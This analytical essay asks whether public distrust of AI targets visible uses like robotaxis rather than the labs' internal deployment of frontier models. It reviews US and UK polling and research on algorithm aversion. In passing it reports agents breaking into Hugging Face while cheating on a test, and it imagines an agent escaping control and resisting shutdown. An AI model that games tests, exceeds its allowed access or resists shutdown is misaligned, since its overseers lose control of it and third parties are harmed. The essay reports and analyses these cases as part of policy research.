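# Public distrust of AI and the location of catastrophic risk

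## The claim that distrust slows the wrong things

Public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is ordinary people's unwillingness to accept or rely on some use of it. People express it in surveys, by refusing a service, or through political opposition. How much this distrust protects them depends on which uses it slows. A driverless taxi passes thousands of people a day, needs state permits, and draws complaints from residents, transit agencies and rival drivers. A language model used inside the company that built it writes code and runs experiments for the staff, and almost nobody outside the company knows what it is doing. Many AI safety researchers consider the model more dangerous than the taxi. If they are right, and if distrust mostly holds back the taxi, then the public is mainly slowing the less dangerous use of AI.

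In California, a company needs approval from two agencies before it can charge for driverless rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission reviews the company's passenger safety plan. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes this process for Waymo, a robotaxi company. The DMV approved a larger service area in November 2025. Waymo filed its revised safety plan on 28 January 2026, and anyone could protest within 20 days. Commission staff asked for more information in May, and the commission approved the plan on 14 August. People can also complain outside this process. The City of Sacramento directs residents to a DMV website for feedback about incidents. Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* reports that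 a gig drivers' union has asked the commission to suspend Waymo's permit, alleging that the cars carried minors travelling alone.

The model in the laboratory goes through no such public procedure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lets employees connect its internal models to the internet, the Slack messaging service, code repositories and company infrastructure. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that outsiders hear so little about such work because they learn only what the company chooses to disclose. Once a product is on the market, users report faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it, whether or not its maker cooperates. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute,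 that safeguards must cover these internal uses as well as public releases.

Outsiders do get some information about AI companies' internal systems. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to provide confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside evaluators access to internal models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture for a similar role. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that the companies entered the evaluation arrangements voluntarily and keep considerable control over what the evaluators can see and what the public hears.

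A *visible use* of AI is one that the people affected encounter directly and can recognise as AI, like the taxi. A *low-visibility use* is one that outsiders seldom encounter, notice or hear about, like the model in the laboratory. Ordinary products can be low-visibility too. For example, a job applicant who never learns that screening software rejected her has no chance to distrust it.

### Four premises

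An early form of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. The car needs government approval, which can take a long time, and the catastrophe does not. His reason is regulation, though, and regulators can be slow for reasons that have nothing to do with public feeling. To blame distrust takes a further step, and to conclude that the distrust is misdirected takes several more. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

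1. Distrust falls mainly on visible uses.
2. Distrust slows the uses it falls on.
3. Catastrophic risk arises mainly in low-visibility uses.
4. Distrust of visible uses does little to restrain low-visibility ones.

*Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, vast economic damage or permanent loss of human control over AI. A pandemic engineered with an AI model's help would qualify, but a fatal robotaxi crash would not.

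The conclusion is that distrust mostly slows uses that carry little catastrophic risk and leaves alone the uses that carry most of it. It follows only if every premise holds. If people distrusted the laboratory's private models as much as they distrust taxis, their distrust would not be biased towards visible uses, so it would not be misdirected. If people distrusted taxis but rode in them anyway, they would be worrying about the wrong thing, but their distrust would not slow the spread of taxis. If catastrophic risk arose mainly in visible products, distrust would be slowing the right uses. And if anger about taxis and hiring software led voters to demand strict rules for the most powerful models, distrust would indirectly restrain the laboratory too.

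Two of the premises contain "mainly" and the last contains "little", so they describe tendencies. The conclusion can therefore be more or less true, and it weakens quickly if several premises hold only by a small margin. "Wrong" here refers only to catastrophic risk. A city that keeps a badly performing robotaxi off its streets may have acted sensibly and still done nothing about that risk.

### Attitude, choice and effect

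Distrust is an attitude, while aversion is a choice. A woman who tells a pollster that she would not feel safe in a driverless taxi expresses distrust, whatever she does next. She shows aversion if she can take either a robotaxi or a human-driven cab and chooses the cab. *Algorithm aversion* has a stricter meaning, which is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm performs at least as well. If the robotaxi were the worse driver, choosing the cab would be prudence rather than algorithm aversion.

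*Friction* is the share by which distrust reduces or delays a use of AI, through any channel. If a city would have had 1,000 robotaxis by next summer but has 900 because people refused rides or lobbied against permits, the friction is 10 per cent.

Strong public distrust of AI can do little to slow its deployment. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law et al., 2025), a review of attitude research, notes that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act. What people tell officials doesn't translate directly into what officials do, either. Fortune (2023) reported that California's regulators voted in August 2023 to expand robotaxi services in San Francisco after six and a half hours of public comment, in which some residents called the cars "creepy" and "deathtraps".

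Waymo's 2026 application is a more awkward case. San Diego's transit agency and its taxicab advisory committee protested that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys, that taxi drivers would lose work, and that local governments deserved a say. Staff ruled these objections out of scope because a protest could not reopen policy the commission had already settled. Twenty-nine other organisations and individuals, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and groups for blind people, wrote in support. The objections do not appear to have changed the decision, but approval took 198 days, compared with 54 for Waymo's previous expansion in 2025, partly because staff asked for more detail about unaccompanied minors and about rider safety during disruptions. The transit agency had also complained about disruptions. That overlap doesn't prove the protest had any influence, but it makes friction caused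 by distrust hard to separate from a regulator's ordinary questions.

The taxicab committee protested because its members feared for their incomes, and a person can oppose robotaxis for that reason while thinking they drive well. Such opposition counts as distrust here, because the term includes unwillingness to accept a use, but improving the cars' driving would not remove it.

Delay can also come without distrust. On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets as well. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from cars that kept entering active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had already made corrections for similar incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates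 effective fixes. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes a video, widely shared in the days around the ban, of a Waymo trying to get past highway patrol vehicles that were controlling traffic, so the ban could be read as a surrender to public alarm. But it counts as friction only to the extent that public alarm made the agency act sooner, or more severely, than the hazard alone would have.

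### From training to release

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly distinguishes frontier models from automated decision systems, which are simpler tools that use past data to predict, say, how a job applicant will perform. Both are called AI, so a person who tells a pollster that she distrusts "AI" may have either in mind, or may not be thinking clearly of either.

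The public gets access to a frontier model late in its development. During training, the company repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings, first on large quantities of data and then by rewarding it for completing tasks. Staff save copies along the way, known as checkpoints, and test them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides this process into three stages. In the research stage, staff train, test and use a model inside sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In *internal deployment*, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. The company runs its own safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

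The middle stage can last a long time. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for about six months before release. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and to use some of them only there. In November 2026, Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, relaying a report by the news site Axios, described the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic as far more capable than the public ones. Such reports rely on unnamed insiders and are hard for outsiders to check. By the time the public reacts to a model's release, employees may have been using it for months.

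By then the model may also have helped to build its successor. *AI research automation* is the use of AI systems to build better ones, for instance by having a model design an experiment, write the code for it and analyse the result. This usually requires an *agent*, a system that uses software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had set a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on the test. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because what a company does with its private models shapes which products exist later and how soon. Internal use therefore also feeds the next round of training.

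This sequence has no equivalent of the 20 days in which anyone may protest a taxi company's filing. The closest thing is a proposal in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor and then wait a fixed time, 10 days at first and perhaps 90 later, before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety tests. This would give testers time, but the public would still have no part in the process.

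### What would test the premises

Surveys are the natural way to test whether distrust falls mainly on visible uses of AI, provided researchers ask the same people about several uses in the same words, including uses the respondents have never encountered. A survey with questions only about taxis and doctors cannot show that people are relaxed about laboratories. Dreksler and colleagues warn that answers shift with the wording and order of questions and with the application being discussed. They also find that the vast majority of survey questions on AI are about what people think, and few are about feelings or behaviour. Researchers also need to distinguish distrust from *salience*, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight people give it when they vote or act. A viral video of a robotaxi near a police car can raise salience overnight. AI research automation has almost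 no salience for a respondent who objects to it strongly once an interviewer has explained it but never thinks about it otherwise. If many people answered that way, the premise would need to be restated to say that visible uses attract most of the attention, but perhaps not most of the distrust.

Testing whether distrust slows rollouts requires records of permit dates, refusals and cancelled projects, not just evidence of people's attitudes. Ideally, the records would cover two similar cities, only one of which had organised opposition. The comparison has to exclude delays caused by product faults, cost or routine paperwork, or those delays will be wrongly attributed to distrust. If rollouts went equally fast with and without opposition, the premise that distrust slows them would fail.

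Where catastrophic risk arises is harder to observe, because no AI catastrophe on the defined scale has yet occurred. The evidence has to come indirectly from incidents that stopped short of disaster, tests of what models can do, and close study of what access they have and who could stop them. A convincing route from a public product to mass harm, such as a publicly available chatbot that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, would be evidence against the premise.

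Distrust of visible AI uses could affect the rest of AI in two opposite ways. *Spillover* occurs when distrust of everyday AI leads people to support regulating frontier AI. For example, a voter might come to favour licences for the largest models after software rejects their job application. If enough voters responded this way, the premise would no longer hold. *Displacement* occurs when a contested use moves to where fewer people can see or object to it. A hospital might withdraw a diagnostic chatbot after patients complain, while staff continue to consult the same model in the back office. Widespread displacement would make matters worse than the premise supposes, because distrust would enlarge the part of AI that outsiders cannot see.

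To detect either effect, researchers have to trace causes through politics, where several usually act at once. OpenAI connects its outside evaluators to commitments it made in a September 2026 White House accord on AI safety, which followed a summer of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Perhaps those incidents would have forced the companies to act even if the public had been comfortable with robotaxis and hiring software. Or perhaps years of irritation with everyday AI had already made politicians more willing to act. Both explanations would lead to the same outside evaluators, but only the second would count as spillover.

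## Which AI uses people distrust most

Americans object strongly to AI making important decisions about people without human supervision. In July and August 2026, Rutgers University researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults about five such decisions: who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole, or priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final call unsupervised. Between 45 and 54 per cent, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved at all. ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025) gave similar results for New Jersey, where 7 to 9 per cent of residents would leave the final decision to AI. Yet nearly three-quarters of the 2026 sample had used at least one major AI tool, and more than a quarter used AI every day.

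In June 2026, the polling company YouGov asked 1,126 US citizens which of a wider range of tasks they would let AI do without human review or oversight. Sixty-five per cent said they definitely would not let it fly a passenger plane they were on. Fifty-seven per cent ruled out letting it drive them and their family on the highway, and the same share ruled out letting it choose military targets and fire weapons. Fifty-five per cent would not let it decide whether they got a job they had applied for.

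The military figure fits poorly with the premise that distrust falls mainly on visible uses. Few civilians will encounter a targeting system, yet as many people refused it as refused the car. They may distrust it despite its low visibility because weapons kill people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey of 1,397 US adults, found a narrower majority on a milder question, with 51 per cent opposing the military's use of AI to select targets and 36 per cent supporting it. In the same poll, 80 per cent were unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor.

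Driverless cars do badly however pollsters word the question. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Seven per cent answered extremely or very comfortable, 16 per cent somewhat, 28 per cent not too comfortable and 43 per cent not at all. A year earlier, the motoring association AAA found that 13 per cent of US drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle and six in ten were afraid to (CollisionWeek, *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, 2025). When YouGov (2025) asked 1,002 adults to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, 78 per cent picked the one with a human driver and 9 per cent the driverless one. Responses were less negative when the question was about the technology in general. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that 32 per cent of citizens were very or somewhat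 enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, so some people may like the idea of driverless cars but not want to ride in one.

Only 5 per cent of Pew's respondents ever ride in a driverless car, so nearly all of them were judging a ride they had never taken. The TBD National Center, which studies travel behaviour, surveyed 8,567 people and found that those who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable riding alone in one. The ride may have reassured them, or people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to take one.

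People also object to some kinds of chatbot answers more than others. In April 2026 YouGov asked 1,082 citizens what publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed to do". YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) shows a near-even split on investment advice, with 39 per cent in favour and 34 per cent against. Opposition rose to 45 per cent for personalised legal advice, 59 per cent for definitive diagnoses or treatment plans, and 76 per cent for instructions for making weapons. Some of the public's firmest objections therefore concern dangerous information, which also worries safety researchers, rather than AI judging the respondent.

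### How far the figures are comparable

Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and Pew recruits its panel at random. Rutgers and YouGov used non-random online samples and then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can correct only for measured differences, such as age, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well also be more at ease with technology than the general population. If so, the Rutgers and YouGov figures understate distrust by an amount that is hard to estimate.

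Question wording matters at least as much. In YouGov's June survey, 25 per cent said they definitely or probably would let AI decide, without human oversight, whether they were approved for a mortgage or loan. A few weeks later, fewer than 10 per cent of the Rutgers sample would give AI the final call on loans. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in a month. YouGov asked what people would accept for themselves, while Rutgers asked what they would allow. The Rutgers results also include a middle option, in which AI assists and a human decides. Some people who told YouGov "probably" might have chosen that option if it had been available.

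The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* records whether respondents in Britain had already heard of each use, while the American polls give little information about this. The institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024 and published the results in March 2025. They questioned 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel about eight uses of AI. Respondents rated separately how beneficial and how concerning they found each use, so a person could see a large benefit and still be worried.

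| Use of AI | What the question measured | Answers | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, loans, college admission, parole, medical priority | Whether AI may make the final call unsupervised | Under 10% would allow it; 45–54% want no AI use at all | Rutgers University, July–August 2026, US |
| Driverless car | Comfort with riding in one | 7% extremely or very comfortable; 16% somewhat; 71% not too or not at all | Pew Research Center, February 2026, US |
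| Driving the respondent's family on the highway | Willingness, without human oversight | 57% definitely not | YouGov, June 2026, US |
| Choosing military targets and firing weapons | Willingness, without human oversight | 57% definitely not | YouGov, June 2026, US |
| Handling the respondent's calls and messages | Willingness, without human oversight | 28% definitely or probably | YouGov, June 2026, US |
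| Reading medical scans, if AI were proven more accurate | Whom to rely on | 81% AI and a human; 14% human only; 3% AI only | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026, US |
| Definitive diagnoses or treatment plans from public AI tools | Whether the tools should be allowed to give them | 18% yes; 59% no | YouGov, April 2026, US |
| Driverless cars | Awareness, concern, benefit | 93% aware; 75% concerned; 45% see a benefit | Ada Lovelace Institute, autumn 2024, UK |
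| Facial recognition in policing | Awareness, concern, benefit | 90% aware; 39% concerned; 91% see a benefit | Ada Lovelace Institute, autumn 2024, UK |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare | Awareness, concern, benefit | 18% aware; 59% concerned; 47% see a benefit | Ada Lovelace Institute, autumn 2024, UK |
| Assessing cancer risk from a scan | Benefit | 86% see a benefit | Ada Lovelace Institute, autumn 2024, UK |

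### Assisting and deciding

People accept AI more readily when a human makes the final decision. In the Rutgers survey, 34 per cent would let AI assist with hiring decisions but not make them, and 26 per cent would let it assist with parole decisions. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the Rutgers report, concludes that people object to AI making unsupervised decisions that significantly affect human lives. But about half the sample wanted no AI in these decisions, even as an assistant.

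Cars show a similar contrast. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* describes a survey in which 53 per cent would not hail a robotaxi, while 64 per cent definitely or probably wanted automatic emergency braking in their next vehicle. Emergency braking takes over a decision for a second or two, quite possibly a life-or-death one, but the driver keeps general control of the car. People may therefore care more about whether a human remains in charge overall than about whether a machine ever makes a decision.

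Acceptance of AI is most striking in medicine. Quinnipiac asked Americans what they would prefer for reading medical scans "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human". Eighty-one per cent wanted AI and a human together, 14 per cent wanted the human alone, and 3 per cent wanted AI alone. Because the question stipulates that the AI is more accurate, it comes closer than the other polls to measuring algorithm aversion. The 14 per cent show that aversion plainly, at least in a hypothetical case. The 81 per cent are harder to classify because the question did not specify how the AI and the human would work together. A radiologist could improve the result by catching the AI's mistakes or worsen it by overruling the AI when it is right.

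In other polls, people may refuse AI simply because they think it does the job badly. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey with Bentley University, reports that Americans rate AI below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026. Between those years, the share who think AI does worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but barely changed for hiring recommendations. Most of those who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to people, not better. Better safety evidence might win over people who refuse a robotaxi because they think it drives badly. But overall opinion of AI has recently worsened, with the share of Americans who think it does more harm than good rising from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026.

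People are much less accepting of medical AI when it addresses the patient directly. In YouGov's April survey, 54 per cent thought public AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even short of a definitive diagnosis, and only 27 per cent thought they should. This is also assistance, since the patient is free to ignore it. But unlike with the scan, no professional stands between the software and the patient, which may explain the difference. In the same survey, 30 per cent had used AI to get health advice, slightly more than the share who thought the tools should be allowed to give medical information, so at least a few people had probably used AI this way without thinking it should be allowed.

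The British results support the same conclusion. Eighty-six per cent saw AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan as beneficial, and 85 per cent named earlier detection as an advantage. Only 36 per cent saw a benefit in mental health chatbots, which 63 per cent found concerning. Support for the cancer software came with a reservation, as 64 per cent of the public worried that professionals would rely on it too heavily. A patient talks to the chatbot but may never learn that software read her scan, so these results fit the premise that people distrust visible uses more. They fit equally well with a preference for keeping a doctor in charge.

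### Concern about uses people have not heard of

The welfare result helps separate those explanations. Only 18 per cent of the UK public had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits such as Universal Credit, but 59 per cent were concerned about it. Even if everyone who had heard of it was concerned, that leaves 41 per cent of the public who were concerned about a use that was new to them when the researchers described it. The same subtraction gives at least 38 per cent for mental health chatbots and 34 per cent for robotic care assistants, which would do physical tasks in hospitals and nursing homes. People can evidently distrust an AI use without having encountered it or even heard of it.

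Across the whole British survey, people's awareness of an AI use had little to do with their concern about it. Most people had heard of driverless cars, facial recognition in policing and large language models such as ChatGPT. Concern about these was 75, 39 and 47 per cent respectively, an average of 54. No more than a quarter had heard of mental health chatbots, robotic care assistants or AI in welfare decisions, where concern averaged 60 per cent. Six uses are too few to establish a rule, and a different choice of examples could easily reverse the order. They do show that people can worry as much about obscure uses as about well-known ones.

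Awareness is also an imperfect measure of visibility. Driverless cars were widely known in Britain in 2024, although hardly anyone there had the chance to ride in one. Facial recognition is also widely known, but a person walking past a police camera may never know that software compared her face with a watchlist. If facial recognition counts as visible because nearly everyone has heard of it, then the public finds a very visible use beneficial and mostly unworrying. Its 39 per cent level of concern fits the premise better if it counts as low-visibility because people seldom notice it in operation, but the welfare figure then needs another explanation. Hiring and loan software raises the same difficulty because applicants may never notice it. Three-quarters of the Rutgers sample wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants.

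Some ethnic groups are much more concerned than the public as a whole, particularly about facial recognition. Its use by police concerned 57 per cent of Black respondents and 52 per cent of Asian respondents, compared with 39 per cent overall. Welfare assessments concerned 71 per cent of Black respondents, compared with 59 per cent of the public. The institute recruited extra people from these groups to allow these comparisons, but it reached only 198 Black respondents, so the figures for that group are less precise.

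Concern about welfare software also rose, from 44 per cent in the institute's 2022–23 survey to 59 per cent in 2024, while awareness of such assessment tools did not increase significantly. Only the later survey included Northern Ireland, and the institute advises caution in comparing the two. Still, the pattern suggests that people had grown more uneasy about AI in general, or about public services, and extended that unease to a system they knew almost nothing about.

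On this evidence, the premise that distrust falls mainly on visible uses is weak as a claim about attitudes. People's willingness to leave AI unsupervised explains the answers better than visibility does, although driverless cars remain among the most distrusted uses in both countries. The premise is stronger as a claim about which uses come to mind, but the evidence for that is also mixed. In its February 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people to name the first type of AI they thought of. Twenty-nine per cent named chatbots and 8 per cent named robots or science fiction, while driverless cars and AI agents were each named by less than half of one per cent. The question recorded only first associations, and someone who dislikes robotaxis may think of them as cars rather than AI. Still, the results do not support the idea that robotaxis dominate the public's picture of AI while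 agents go unnoticed.

### Agents and laboratories

Pollsters' questions about AI agents have mostly been about errands. In April 2026, YouGov asked how much people would let an AI shopping agent spend without their final approval. In June, it asked about tasks an agent would do, without using the word "agent", and errands were among the least unpopular. Twenty-eight per cent said they would definitely or probably let AI negotiate a major purchase for them without human oversight, and 28 per cent said the same about letting it handle and answer their calls and messages. Among people who use AI at least daily, 52 per cent would let it negotiate.

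These agents act for the person answering the question, who gains from them and can presumably switch them off. An enterprise agent acts for the company that sets it to work on its records, code and customer accounts. YouGov's questions for workers are closer to this case, but they are about AI as a manager. Sixty-one per cent of American workers said they definitely would not let AI decide whether they or a colleague was laid off, and 31 per cent definitely would not let it assign their daily tasks and set their schedule. Workers would notice either of these uses, but neither question covers an agent whose work they might not notice, such as one that rewrites the company's software overnight.

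None of the surveys cited here includes a question about internal deployment or AI research automation. The closest question is in *2025 Poll Results* (2025) by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. It found that 63 per cent of Britons backed prohibiting AI that could recursively self-improve, or repeatedly make itself more capable. The question describes a frightening prospect and comes from an organisation that wants a ban, and it gives little indication of how people would react to a model that writes training code while engineers review it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers off switches, tests before release and machines smarter than humans, but reports no question on what companies do with a model before they release it.

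This gap exists because pollsters ask about things respondents can picture, though a longer search might turn up a poll that asked about internal deployment. Without one, nobody can say whether the public distrusts driverless cars more than internal deployment. The gap may also have a political effect, because legislators can cite poll numbers on driverless cars but not on unreleased models.

A March 2026 survey of 2,500 US adults gives some indirect evidence of how people would answer. Those who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose its use for analysing military and intelligence data, according to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026). Intelligence analysis is about as far from public view as a laboratory's internal work, so if wariness carries over from AI taxis to AI intelligence analysis,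 it would probably carry over to AI research too. The British welfare figures also show that many people will express concern about a system when they first hear of it.

People's answers about something they have just heard of can be unstable, though. AI research automation takes several sentences to explain, and the wording of each can affect the response. The same work could be described as "AI that improves itself," which sounds like AI escaping control, or as "software that helps engineers test software," which sounds like an office tool. A fairer test would tell half the respondents that staff approve every change the model makes and the other half that nobody does, then do the same for the taxi with and without a safety driver. If supervision matters more than visibility, removing the human should increase objections to the laboratory about as much as objections to the taxi.

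## Why visible uses attract distrust

Psychologists have several explanations for distrust of AI, and only some of them require people to see the AI at work. Watching a robotaxi block a junction gives a pedestrian a reason to distrust robotaxis, but someone who believes that software cannot judge character may object to hiring software she has never encountered. Explanations that don't depend on direct experience are needed because many people worry about AI uses they first heard about from a pollster.

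### Seeing an algorithm err

The term algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. In the first, 361 participants played business school admissions officers, whose task was to forecast from real past students' application details how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some participants first made 15 forecasts and learned the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

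The model forecast better than the humans in all five experiments, but people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among participants who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger on average, did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model beat the human, yet even they were less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen it perform. In one experiment with 410 people, that difference could have been due to chance, but it appeared again when the experiment was repeated with 1,036.

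*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes. The 2015 results support the low tolerance for mistakes better than the desire for perfection. When the task was to rank US states by number of airline passengers, participants thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right. Among those who thought so, 63 per cent bet on the model if they had not seen it perform, compared with 55 per cent if they had. Participants also rated humans as better at learning from mistakes, which would give them a reason to forgive a person's mistakes but not a model's.

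The experiments measured how people react after seeing errors, and they do not show that people dislike algorithms in general. Participants who had seen no forecasts had more confidence in the model than in themselves. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews later work and concludes that both reactions occur, depending on the context, and that aversion is often stronger among subject experts.

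Aversion to algorithms persists. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the general public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice at a rate of 45.1 per cent, and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point at a rate of 44.4 per cent. The paper acknowledges that some of them may have been confident in their first answer, so the figures probably overstate active distrust.

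A driverless car makes its mistakes in the street, where people who may never have ridden in one can see them. If the 2015 result carries over from forecasting formulas to cars, people will lose more trust in the car after a mistake than they would in a human driver who made the same one. When an agent inside a company corrupts a customer database, the staff may lose confidence in the agent, but outsiders don't see the mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors, or when they don't see the algorithm itself, as is often the case for patients in doctors' offices.

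That directly supports a link between visibility and distrust, but the distrust comes from seeing errors. A passenger whose robotaxi ride goes smoothly sees the technology work without error, which may be why people who have ridden in self-driving cars are more comfortable with them.

### Tasks that seem to need a person

People also distrust algorithms with tasks they think require intuition or feeling. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, found that consumers trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which are open to interpretation. Consumers considered algorithms better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

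Castelo and colleagues ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. In one of the field studies, they ran four Facebook advertisements, which offered dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 per cent of people clicked on the human's advertisement and 0.5 per cent on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8 and 1.6 per cent, which Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) treats as equal. Clicking on an advertisement requires no commitment, so these rates show interest more than reliance.

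The second field study changed only the description of the task. More people clicked on an algorithm's dating advice when the advertisement claimed that studies favoured objective, quantifiable data for choosing whom to date. Whether people think a task needs a human therefore depends partly on how it is described. Evidence that the algorithm performs better may not be enough on its own to overcome distrust, because Castelo and colleagues found people less likely to believe such evidence when they considered the task subjective.

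This explains distrust of AI in hiring much better than distrust of driverless cars, because driving seems closer to giving directions than to choosing a partner. A different reason for caution about cars, from the same research, is that consumers are less willing to rely on algorithms when a bad result would have serious consequences. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people are also more sceptical of AI when they see it as replacing judgment or threatening civil liberties.

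Inside a company, the reaction to an AI agent's error would depend on the agent's job. An error in matching invoices to payments would look like a fault in data analysis, and people who heard about it might not be bothered. An error in choosing which employees to dismiss would confirm many people's doubts about machines' judgment. Automating AI research involves both kinds of work, since running tests looks objective but deciding which experiments are worth running does not.

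### The belief that one's own case is unique

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that patients resist automated care because they expect it to overlook what is particular about them, a concern they called uniqueness neglect. In a series of experiments, people were less willing to use care from a computer than from a human provider, and those who saw themselves as more unusual resisted it more. The resistance went away when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

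The last result fits the public's preference for having AI and a human read medical scans together. Similarly, participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments thought humans were better than the model at treating each student individually, but saw no such human advantage when the task was to rank states by number of airline passengers. People apparently worry about a formula ignoring individual differences mainly when it assesses people.

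Uniqueness neglect has little bearing on a car crash, because a good driver doesn't need to know much about the passenger. It would matter a great deal if a company's AI agent wrongly refused someone's insurance claim. The claimant could resent being treated as an average case even if she never saw the software and learned of it only from a letter. The belief that AI treats people as average cases could also help explain the British concern about welfare software.

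### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards far more than their death tolls would suggest. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes surveys in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on a list of characteristics. Statistical analysis sorted the characteristics into two main groups. *Dread* covers hazards that people feel they cannot control, that may kill many at once, or that harm some people for the benefit of others. *Unfamiliarity*, which Slovic called unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted governments to regulate it.

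A driverless car crash scores fairly high on both dread and unfamiliarity. The passenger has no control and may die, and the technology is new. A crash kills few people at a time, which should limit the dread. But Slovic argued that a small accident in a poorly understood system can cause great alarm because people take it as a warning of worse to come. They don't take an ordinary car crash that way because people already know how drivers fail.

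A routine error by an AI agent inside a company should cause much less dread. If the agent deletes a week of sales records, nobody dies and the staff can restore a backup. The error is unfamiliar and hard for outsiders to observe, but an unfamiliar risk causes little fear if people don't also dread it.

By contrast, an agent that escaped the company's control, copied itself to other computers and resisted shutdown could cause mass harm, and few people would understand how it worked. Slovic's account therefore predicts that people would strongly fear runaway AI once they heard of it, even if its visibility was low.

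Some people also tend to see more danger in general than others do. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 US adults from a Pew survey into four groups by their views of AI's risks. The most worried group, labelled "Extreme Alarm", made up 29.1 per cent. Groups more concerned about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other hazards on their local roads as worse problems. However, their answers when comparing AI with human drivers depended on trust in AI, not on level of concern. Fear of driverless cars in a poll may therefore reflect both a general sense of danger and a specific doubt about the technology.

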